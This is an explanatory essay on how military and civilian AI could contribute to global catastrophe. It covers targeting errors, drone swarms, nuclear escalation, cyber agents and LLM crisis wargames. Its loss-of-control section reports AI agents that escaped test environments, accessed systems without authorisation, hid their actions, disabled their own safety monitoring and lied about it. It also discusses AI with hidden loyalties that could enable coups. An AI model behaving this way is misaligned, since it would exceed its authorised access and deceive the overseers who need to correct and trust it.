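Drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine by most estimates, but human pilots steer most of the drones. AI mainly helps at the end of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot picks the target on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

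Software that finds targets on its own works less well. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The Ukrainian drone makers in that article have a person decide whether to strike because they consider the danger to bystanders too high. Another reason for caution is that they are fighting in their own country, where a mistake could kill their own soldiers.

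The United States is trying to catch up in this kind of warfare. Around the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the deployment of drones and AI. It should begin operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

### Why human approval did not prevent the errors

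People made the final decision in Minab and, by every account, in Gaza. Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school* reports that Cooper said humans approved the strikes in Iran. The usual explanation for why human approval didn't help is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong.

There is some recent evidence of such a bias among chatbot users. Researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people spend less and less time checking a chatbot's answers, and rely on its judgement even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton paper reported in February that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) applies both findings to intelligence analysts, who have training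 that ordinary users lack but also work under more time pressure.

The ship case fits this explanation best. The analyst accepted a chatbot's answer, and commanders then accepted a report in a familiar format that didn't show where the answer came from. Lavender fits too, if the officers' account is right. Minab fits only partly. Bloomberg's sources describe too much trust in Maven, while CNN's describe officials who ignored a machine's warnings, though haste would explain both.

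Human approval also fails because the approver often has the same information as the machine. Suppose 10% of recommended targets are wrong and a reviewer with independent information catches nine in ten of these errors. About 1% of the approved targets will be wrong. If the reviewer sees only the data that caused the software's errors, nearly 10% will be wrong, however conscientious the reviewer is. In the Minab case, a careful officer would have checked the official database and found the site listed as military.

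Human review prevented a disaster in the case of the ship because officials checked the evidence behind the report. Petrov also looked beyond the computer's warning in 1983. A rule that a person must approve each strike does not guarantee this kind of check. The person also needs time, a separate source of information and permission to say no. Schuler notes CNN's finding that the US armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced with AI.

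### Can AI make targeting more accurate?

Supporters of military AI argue that people make terrible mistakes too, especially when they are tired, frightened or short of time. The figures from Ukraine are probably their best evidence. When more drones hit the vehicles their pilots chose, fewer are likely to hit something else, and the army needs fewer drones and explosives to destroy each target. But these figures measure whether a weapon hits what the pilot selected, so they don't show that AI is better at telling a soldier from a farmer.

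Evidence on that second ability is weaker. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. AI has improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. Commercial images of Minab from 2018 showed the coloured walls and a football pitch, and software that routinely compared images of every planned target might well have caught the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that the inquiry exposed gaps that AI is now supposed to close.

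The record of civilian harm, however, is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017. But if AI had made strikes much safer for civilians, one would hope to see some sign of it.

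Accuracy per strike is also the wrong measure if AI changes how many strikes an army carries out. If software halves the rate of mistakes but allows ten times as many strikes, the number of mistakes rises fivefold. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. An army could instead use the time it saves for checking. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official spoke of using AI to speed up strikes, while officials at Special Operations Command described it as a way to give troops more time. The ship report came from Special Operations Command, the more cautious of the two, so leaders' good intentions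 are evidently not enough.

### How large is the harm?

AI contributed to between 150 and 182 deaths in Minab, though the extent of its role is uncertain. In Gaza it may have contributed to thousands of deaths, but nobody can say how many of those people would have died without it under the same rules of engagement. It would take about 60,000 strikes as deadly as the one in Minab to kill ten million people, the threshold for a global catastrophe. That is more than four times the number of American strikes in the Iran war.

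The public record is probably incomplete, and it leans towards countries whose soldiers and officials talk to reporters. Other states and their allies also use AI. Schuler reports that in September Anthropic disclosed that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to help build software for tracking American naval forces using public information. But undisclosed cases would have to be enormously worse than the known ones to change the scale of the harm.

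Nobody died in the ship incident, but it may matter most for judging the risk of catastrophe. If boarding the ship had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that killed ten million people, the expected toll would have been 10,000 deaths, far more than in Minab. That probability is invented, and the Yinhe affair suggests the real one was small. But if the real numbers are anything like these, most of the danger from military AI comes from rare mistakes between great powers, and very little from the kinds of errors that have killed people so far.

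## How could military AI cause a global catastrophe?

Known uses of military AI have not come close to killing ten million people, so a global catastrophe would have to happen in a new way. Writers have suggested it could come from swarms of autonomous weapons, a nuclear war that AI helps to start, fighting too fast for people to stop, cyber weapons that escape control, or an attack by a country afraid of losing the AI race. Of these, only nuclear war could kill that many people with weapons that already exist. The others look most dangerous as ways of starting a nuclear war.

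AI could matter even if it changed the odds of war only slightly. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war with more than ten million deaths before 2050, as Metaculus forecasters once estimated, and AI raises it to 22%. The extra two percentage points come to at least 200,000 expected deaths. No one has a good estimate of AI's real effect on the odds, and it could also lower them.

### Swarms of autonomous weapons

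*Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, shows tiny drones that find people and kill them with explosive charges. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that such a drone might cost $100. If half the drones failed, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 of them, at a cost of $20 million. Aguirre doubled that to $40 million to cover delivery. At that rate, killing ten million people would cost $4 billion, which many governments could afford.

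Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, doubt that drone swarms could kill even one million people in the near future, partly because of limits on production. They cite a 2019 forecast that militaries would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones worldwide over the next decade. The consumer market was much larger, at about five million drones in 2020, but on Aguirre's assumptions, killing ten million people would still take four years of its output.

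This part of the case is weaker than it used to be, since Ukraine alone now builds more than a million drones a year. Most of them need a pilot, but a determined great power could probably make autonomous ones in similar numbers.

Delivery is a harder problem. Very small drones have little range, battery life or room for explosives, so an attacker would have to bring millions of them close to cities in several parts of the world before anyone could react. With larger bombs, the attacker would need fewer drones but would have to make and move the bombs.

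The weakest part of this scenario is probably motive, because a state able to build such a swarm would usually have better ways to kill millions of people. Maas and colleagues cite cost estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. The drone expert Zachary Kallenborn, whom they quote, thinks a swarm could do as much harm as the Hiroshima bomb but not as much as most modern nuclear weapons. Alexey Turchin, another researcher, thinks swarms could cause a global catastrophe only if drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, armies adopted swarms as strategic weapons, and more advanced AI arrived late.

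Terrorists might have the motive, but they lack the factories and would struggle to prepare such an attack in secret. They could use a few drones to spread a pathogen or attack a nuclear power station. Most of the deaths would then come from the pathogen or the reactor, and human-piloted drones would work nearly as well.

Motive is a much weaker safeguard when a government wants to kill part of its own population. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as cases that need more research. Nuclear weapons would be of little use for this because they would destroy the country, whereas autonomous weapons could pick out particular victims and would not refuse orders. The government could also kill over months or years, so it would not need millions of drones at once.

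### Nuclear escalation

Nuclear weapons could kill on this scale. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Smoke from burning cities might kill many more by cooling the climate. According to research that Maas and colleagues cite, 100 bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% in the first five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute these climate models, but direct deaths alone would far exceed ten million in a large nuclear war. It is uncertain whether AI makes such a war more likely.

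Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which it could:

1. A state could let AI authorise a nuclear launch, or choose the targets after a person has ordered one.
2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think. The mere belief that an enemy's AI is fast might be enough to rush them.
3. AI could fail in systems on the edges of nuclear command and control, such as electricity grids, intelligence databases or the vehicles that carry warheads.
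4. AI-generated disinformation could mislead leaders in a crisis. A third country or a terrorist group might even spread it to set two nuclear powers against each other.
5. Hackers could use AI to break into nuclear command and control.
6. AI could help one country find another's nuclear forces, which would make a first strike more tempting.

Films have made handing the launch decision to AI the most familiar of these scenarios, but it is probably the least likely, since few leaders want to give that decision up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will stay in control of it. The Soviet Union came closest to automation with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once officers had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch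 the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a small crew still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior defence officials have rejected the idea.

Time pressure, faulty software and disinformation can cause a nuclear war only if someone believes a false report and acts on it. Petrov doubted his computers' warning, but the American commanders preparing to board the Chinese ship believed their report until shortly before the operation. A leader would surely want more evidence before launching nuclear weapons than before boarding a ship, but an American president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, which isn't long enough to discover that an analyst used a chatbot.

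A cyberattack could cause escalation even if it didn't damage nuclear forces. Some countries use the same satellites and communications for nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to disrupt only the conventional ones could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Britain is less exposed to this mistake, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines and their command system doesn't support conventional operations. Attackers have a strong reason to avoid an enemy's nuclear systems, but they may not know which computers are part of those systems.

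The argument about finding nuclear forces mostly concerns submarines, which are hard to find and so can retaliate after a surprise attack. Cheap underwater drones with good AI might track them, but an attacker would have to find nearly all of them, because a single survivor could destroy a dozen cities or more. With an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, the attacker would have only a 35% chance of finding all ten. A country would need extraordinary confidence to attack on those odds, but the submarines' owner might not know how good its enemy's drones were. It might put its other missiles on higher alert to be safe, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

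All six dangers would be much greater during a conventional war between nuclear powers. In peacetime, a leader who gets a strange report will probably wait, but during such a war an attack is plausible and both sides are already trying to destroy each other's sensors and communications.

### Fighting faster than people can think

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off the value of American shares in about half an hour, and prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre warns of a military equivalent, a "flash war", in which two countries' automated systems would respond to each other within seconds, each following its instructions, and start a battle that neither government had ordered. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no authority that both sides obey exists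 to halt a war in the same way.

Dozens of countries already have ships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. These guns are defensive and have a short range, so they are unlikely to set off a war by reacting to each other. The danger would grow if navies also automated the decision to fire back at whoever launched the missile.

A flash war would still be unlikely to kill ten million people by itself. Missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, ships run out of ammunition, and people control the nuclear weapons. Machines might sink several ships and kill thousands of sailors before anyone intervened, and then governments would have to decide what to do. Clauset and colleagues found that large wars have typically become large by escalating after they began, so these decisions would probably matter more than the first few minutes. A government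 that had just lost part of its fleet would be under great pressure to retaliate, and might not believe that the other side's attack was a mistake.

### Cyber weapons that escape control

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that researchers have worried too much about killer robots and too little about military cyber agents, AI systems that plan and carry out hacking operations on their own. These agents can act at machine speed without running out of fuel or ammunition. A malfunctioning robot can do only so much damage before it needs fuel or repairs, but a cyber agent could copy itself to computers around the world, and nobody could be sure of having deleted every copy.

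States have reasons to build such agents. Threatening another country's electricity, water or fuel is a powerful form of coercion. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government, much as Perimeter would have done. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into deploying these agents before testing them properly.

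Dubber and Lazar reply to the objection that AI agents are too unreliable to work for long without supervision. They argue that an agent on a computer network faces less ambiguity than a robot on a street, because networks follow strict rules and label their own data. In 2017, the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. The objection has looked even weaker since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

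A second objection is that defenders would notice such large programs moving between computers. But thieves have repeatedly copied hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations without being detected quickly. Dubber and Lazar concede that running a model in pieces across many hijacked computers would be slow and difficult, but they consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

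The weakest step in the argument is from broken infrastructure to millions of deaths. Dubber and Lazar count events as catastrophes if they are at least about as severe as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people. That is about a fortieth of the ten million deaths that would make a catastrophe global. The damage from WannaCry and NotPetya would have to be about 700 times greater to reach the economic threshold of ten trillion dollars. To kill ten million people, an agent would probably have to keep electricity and water off for months in several large countries while engineers tried to restore them by hand. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, separate networks and paper records, which would make that harder.

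So many deaths seem more likely to come from an agent that disrupts nuclear command and control, or that one government mistakes for another's deliberate attack. This would be both a loss of control and a military disaster, and it would not require superintelligence. People who fear rogue AI and people who fear armies therefore both have reason to oppose building such agents.

### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

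AI might also lead a government to start a war deliberately. The best-known theory of why starting a war could be rational is in the political scientist Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War kills people and destroys wealth, so two countries should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why they might fail. Each may hide or exaggerate its strength, so that they disagree about who would win, or one may be unable to make a believable promise about the future, which is called a commitment problem.

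Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. The winner would keep the territory for good. A is stronger today, but B is growing.

| | A's chance of winning | What A expects from war | A's share in deals that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70% | 70 − 10 = 60 | 60 to 80 |
| After B has grown | 30% | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 to 40 |

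Today, both countries would accept a deal that gives A 70 and B 30. But once B is stronger, it can threaten war and demand a new deal, in which A gets 40 at most. A expects 60 from fighting now, so it attacks. B would promise never to reopen the deal, but A has no reason to believe it. B could also offer A the whole territory for now, but that won't be enough if B is about to become stronger.

If p₁ is A's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later, V the value of the territory, and c the cost of war to each country, A will attack when

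(p₁ − p₂) × V > c(A) + c(B)

In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 20. If A's chance were to fall only to 60%, the left side would be 10, and the two countries could avoid war. Whether the countries can avoid war therefore depends on how far and how fast power shifts. *War as a Commitment Problem* similarly concludes that large, rapid shifts in power can explain preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory.

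AI could cause an unusually large and rapid shift. If B were about to build superintelligence, A's chance of winning might fall from 70% to 5%, and the left side of the formula would rise to 65. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. The country in the lead might attack too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers wars to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

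Nuclear weapons greatly increase the right side of the formula. In a full nuclear war, A and B would lose much more than 65, and probably more than anything they were fighting over. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve the US nuclear monopoly, but the United States did not do it. In the 1960s it considered and rejected an attack on China's nuclear programme. But leaders would expect to lose much less from sabotage or a limited strike on data centres than from a full war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. A great power might well retaliate if its data centres were bombed. Leaders might also accept enormous losses if they thought a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence.

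The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that the country falling behind would know when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for starting one. A missile test or a uranium plant is much easier to recognise than a training run that is about to succeed. But uncertainty could also make war more likely. The same paper warns that a policy of threatening such attacks would leave each side nearly paranoid about the other and ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

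In a dissertation on preventive war, Fuerst argues that researchers generally overrate the danger of power shifts, because rising states have strong incentives to reassure their rivals and this often works. In the example, B would lose a great deal if A attacked, so it should be willing to slow down or let A's inspectors in. Reassurance may be harder with AI, since letting inspectors examine a model could help the rival copy it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to "ride out" a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. If that worked, falling behind would be less dangerous, and there would be less reason to attack first. This seems a sensible aim whatever happens with AI, although nobody can be sure of defending against a system much more capable than any that exists.

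### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

All these routes depend on what people decide in a crisis, and those people may increasingly consult language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Several research groups have therefore tested how these models behave in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly, and to build up their armed forces.

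In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which for GPT-3.5 came to about one attack per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." It chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, or roughly 20 per simulation.

Models have become much more capable since then, but not reliably peaceful. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In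 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

In the simulations, models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents changed to full-scale war. GPT-5.2 was also much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all its games with a deadline and 17% of those without one. A test without time pressure could therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

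However, Payne's set-up encouraged escalation. The countries were fictional, one had a risk-taking leader, and in some scenarios a model was told that its opportunity might not come again. Territory determined who was winning, and a model that lost got no credit for keeping the peace. It is not very surprising that models willing to play such a game used the strongest options available.

The newest study, by Jensen and colleagues, is much larger, and its results are less dramatic. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the share of answers in which a model chose either to use nuclear weapons or to threaten to use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for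 GLM. The average was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is per decision and the second is per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear attack. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the pressure of Payne's scenarios and from models reacting to each other.

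The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them as advisers. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officers could ask the same model the same question and get conflicting advice on whether to threaten nuclear war.

Small changes in instructions can also greatly change a model's behavior. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and its nuclear attacks to zero. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often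 when they reason in Japanese than in English. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 words can make a model much more peaceful, a careless or hawkish user could presumably make it more warlike just as easily. Fujimoto and Benz note that no one can currently verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophic decisions in military use.

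The main objection to all these experiments is that a model's choices in a simulation may not match those it would make in a real crisis. No real cities are at stake, and a model may choose what would happen in a novel or a strategy textbook. Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Human players also behave differently in games than in office, so the fairest comparison is between models and people in the same game, but there are few such comparisons. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with, although they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

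The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often AI would start a nuclear war, but better evidence that models' advice in a crisis can change sharply with a deadline or a few extra words. This instability matters only if leaders rely on the advice, though automation bias and lack of time would both encourage them to.

### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also prevent some of these wars. One of Fearon's two main causes of war is disagreement about who would win, and better intelligence should reduce that disagreement. If AI made preparations for an invasion easier to spot, surprise attacks would be harder to plan. Simulations might also help, since planners could have models play through thousands of crises to find where a policy is likely to fail. Payne sees this as a major use for models, provided researchers first establish where their reasoning differs from people's.

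Better warning systems may be the most valuable application. Suppose an early-warning system detects every real attack but gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. An alarm is then a thousand times more likely to be false than real. Using AI to compare alarms with other sensors and dismiss 99% of the false ones would cut false alarms to one per century. But each remaining alarm would still be ten times more likely to be false than real, and leaders might trust it more because alarms had become rare. The software would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack.

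Software that searches satellite images for undeclared missile launchers could help countries verify an arms control treaty, but it could also help them destroy the launchers in a first strike. A treaty can limit this problem by letting inspectors count weapons at intervals instead of tracking them all the time. New START worked roughly this way for its first nine years, with each side allowed up to 18 inspections a year and submarines able to hide again once they left port. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

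## Which AI dangers do not depend on war?

Several dangers of AI would remain even if every army stopped using it. AI companies would still test systems they don't fully control, and terrorists could still ask a chatbot for help with a virus. Even in peacetime, AI could let a small group take power or slowly leave most people without influence. A policy aimed only at armies would do little about these dangers, which is a strong reason not to treat AI risk as mainly military.

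### How the International AI Safety Report sorts the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, also made the estimates of great-power war discussed earlier. The report sorts the risks into three categories.

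| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; effects on people's ability to think and choose for themselves |

None of these eight risks is specifically military, and the scope statement neither includes nor excludes armed forces. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explicitly left out lethal autonomous weapons because other forums deal with them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military applications an important part of AI safety but doesn't examine them.

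These reports mostly didn't assess military AI, so they aren't evidence that experts consider it a minor danger. The 2026 categories also describe how harm happens, not who is using the AI, so military cases can fit into them. The false report about the Chinese ship, for instance, was a reliability failure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, similarly concludes that AI risk isn't confined to any single domain.

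### Loss of control

According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and has enough access to the outside world to cause harm.

Such a tendency can arise by accident, because developers train AI systems on examples and rewards and can't fully predict what the systems will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. That mistake was harmless, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal might hide that goal or resist being shut down, since it couldn't achieve its goal if someone switched it off.

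Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Agents still lost track of long tasks, although the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026, agents began to cause problems outside the laboratory.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, without authorisation. It was on a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines, according to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached patients' personal details. The company told the government only in September, and apologised for the breach and its slow response. Information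 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays within the government too.

In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly notify the government of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", or face financial penalties. It is still unclear whether the OpenAI breach broke any Australian law.

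The Hugging Face break-in was part of a larger pattern. In August OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the company's own systems during internal tests, worked together, and sometimes tried to conceal what they were doing (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026). Agents also made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, saying it resembled incidents the company had already disclosed (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Fortune (2026) describes agents leaving links for one another on a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built.

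Anthropic admitted that its models had also escaped a test environment. Both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and on tasks so difficult that the agents cheated, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

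These incidents did little known damage, and most of the agents seem to have been trying to finish the tasks people had given them. That fits Biddle's comparison with a missile that veers off course. But missiles don't help each other or tamper with the equipment that monitors them. The ordinary causes aren't very reassuring either, because companies will keep making small mistakes and setting difficult tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a minor case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal.

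The main doubt is whether agents like these could ever keep people from regaining control. There is no public evidence yet that one has done so outside a laboratory, and experts disagree about whether AI will acquire the necessary abilities. Military use could make a loss of control much more harmful, because armed forces might connect AI to weapons and critical networks. But these incidents began in companies' research and testing, so limits on armies would not have prevented them.

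### Biological misuse

A small group that wanted to kill ten million people would probably have to use a disease, because a disease spreads by itself. Lack of skill is one obstacle for such groups. Suppose that 10,000 people could make a pandemic virus, and that one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the desire would be 0.01. If AI gave the skill to a million people, that number would rise to 1. These figures are invented, but they show how AI could greatly increase the danger without making anyone more malicious.

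There is some evidence that AI can supply part of this skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out dangerous help with such weapons.

Specialised software for designing proteins and other biological materials is harder to control, because much of it is free to download. One review found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, were fully open source. A separate survey, of 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

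However, answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. A terrorist would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical experience. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax in Tokyo and killed nobody, partly because it used a vaccine strain. That failure suggests biological weapons are difficult to make, though a good adviser might have noticed the mistake.

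Experiments haven't settled how much AI helps people make weapons. Researchers can't legally or safely have volunteers make a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Early studies found that AI made little or no difference compared with internet access alone, but they were small and used older models. A more recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially. But success at a harmless task may not carry over to a real weapon, where a single failed step can ruin the attempt.

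A state's biological weapons programme would be a military matter, as the Soviet one was. But most of the defences Bengio and colleagues discuss are civilian, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks and developing vaccines faster. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, which have killed at least as large a share of humanity as war has.

### AI-assisted hacking

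AI helps hackers find weaknesses in software and attack more targets at once. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

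Australia's figures point in the same direction. Its cybersecurity agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). But this is not a count of AI attacks, and an agency may issue more warnings because it is looking harder. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much of any such trend is due to AI.

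The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses. And it would be hard to kill millions of people directly, even with a severe cyberattack. Hacking therefore looks less likely than an engineered disease to cause a global catastrophe in peacetime.

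Some of this hacking is military. The Australian agency named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, and some state hackers work for armed forces. But criminals can use the same tools, and a hospital whose computers stop working has the same problem whoever is responsible. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that misuse of civilian AI for cyberattacks, influence operations and weapons development can threaten international peace. Even someone worried only about war would therefore have to pay attention to civilian AI.

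### Taking power without a war

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, someone trying to take power would need far fewer people to cooperate.

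"AI-Enabled Coups" highlights the risks from AI systems built to obey a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. A president could openly replace disobedient officials with AI systems that follow orders. The head of an AI company might secretly train loyalty to the company into systems that the government then buys.

The evidence for hidden loyalties is limited. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues think no one has proven that this can be done in practice with systems that matter. Some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. A takeover would also be difficult while several companies and countries have AI of similar quality, because rivals could use their own systems to detect or resist it. The danger would be much greater if one group gained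 a large lead.

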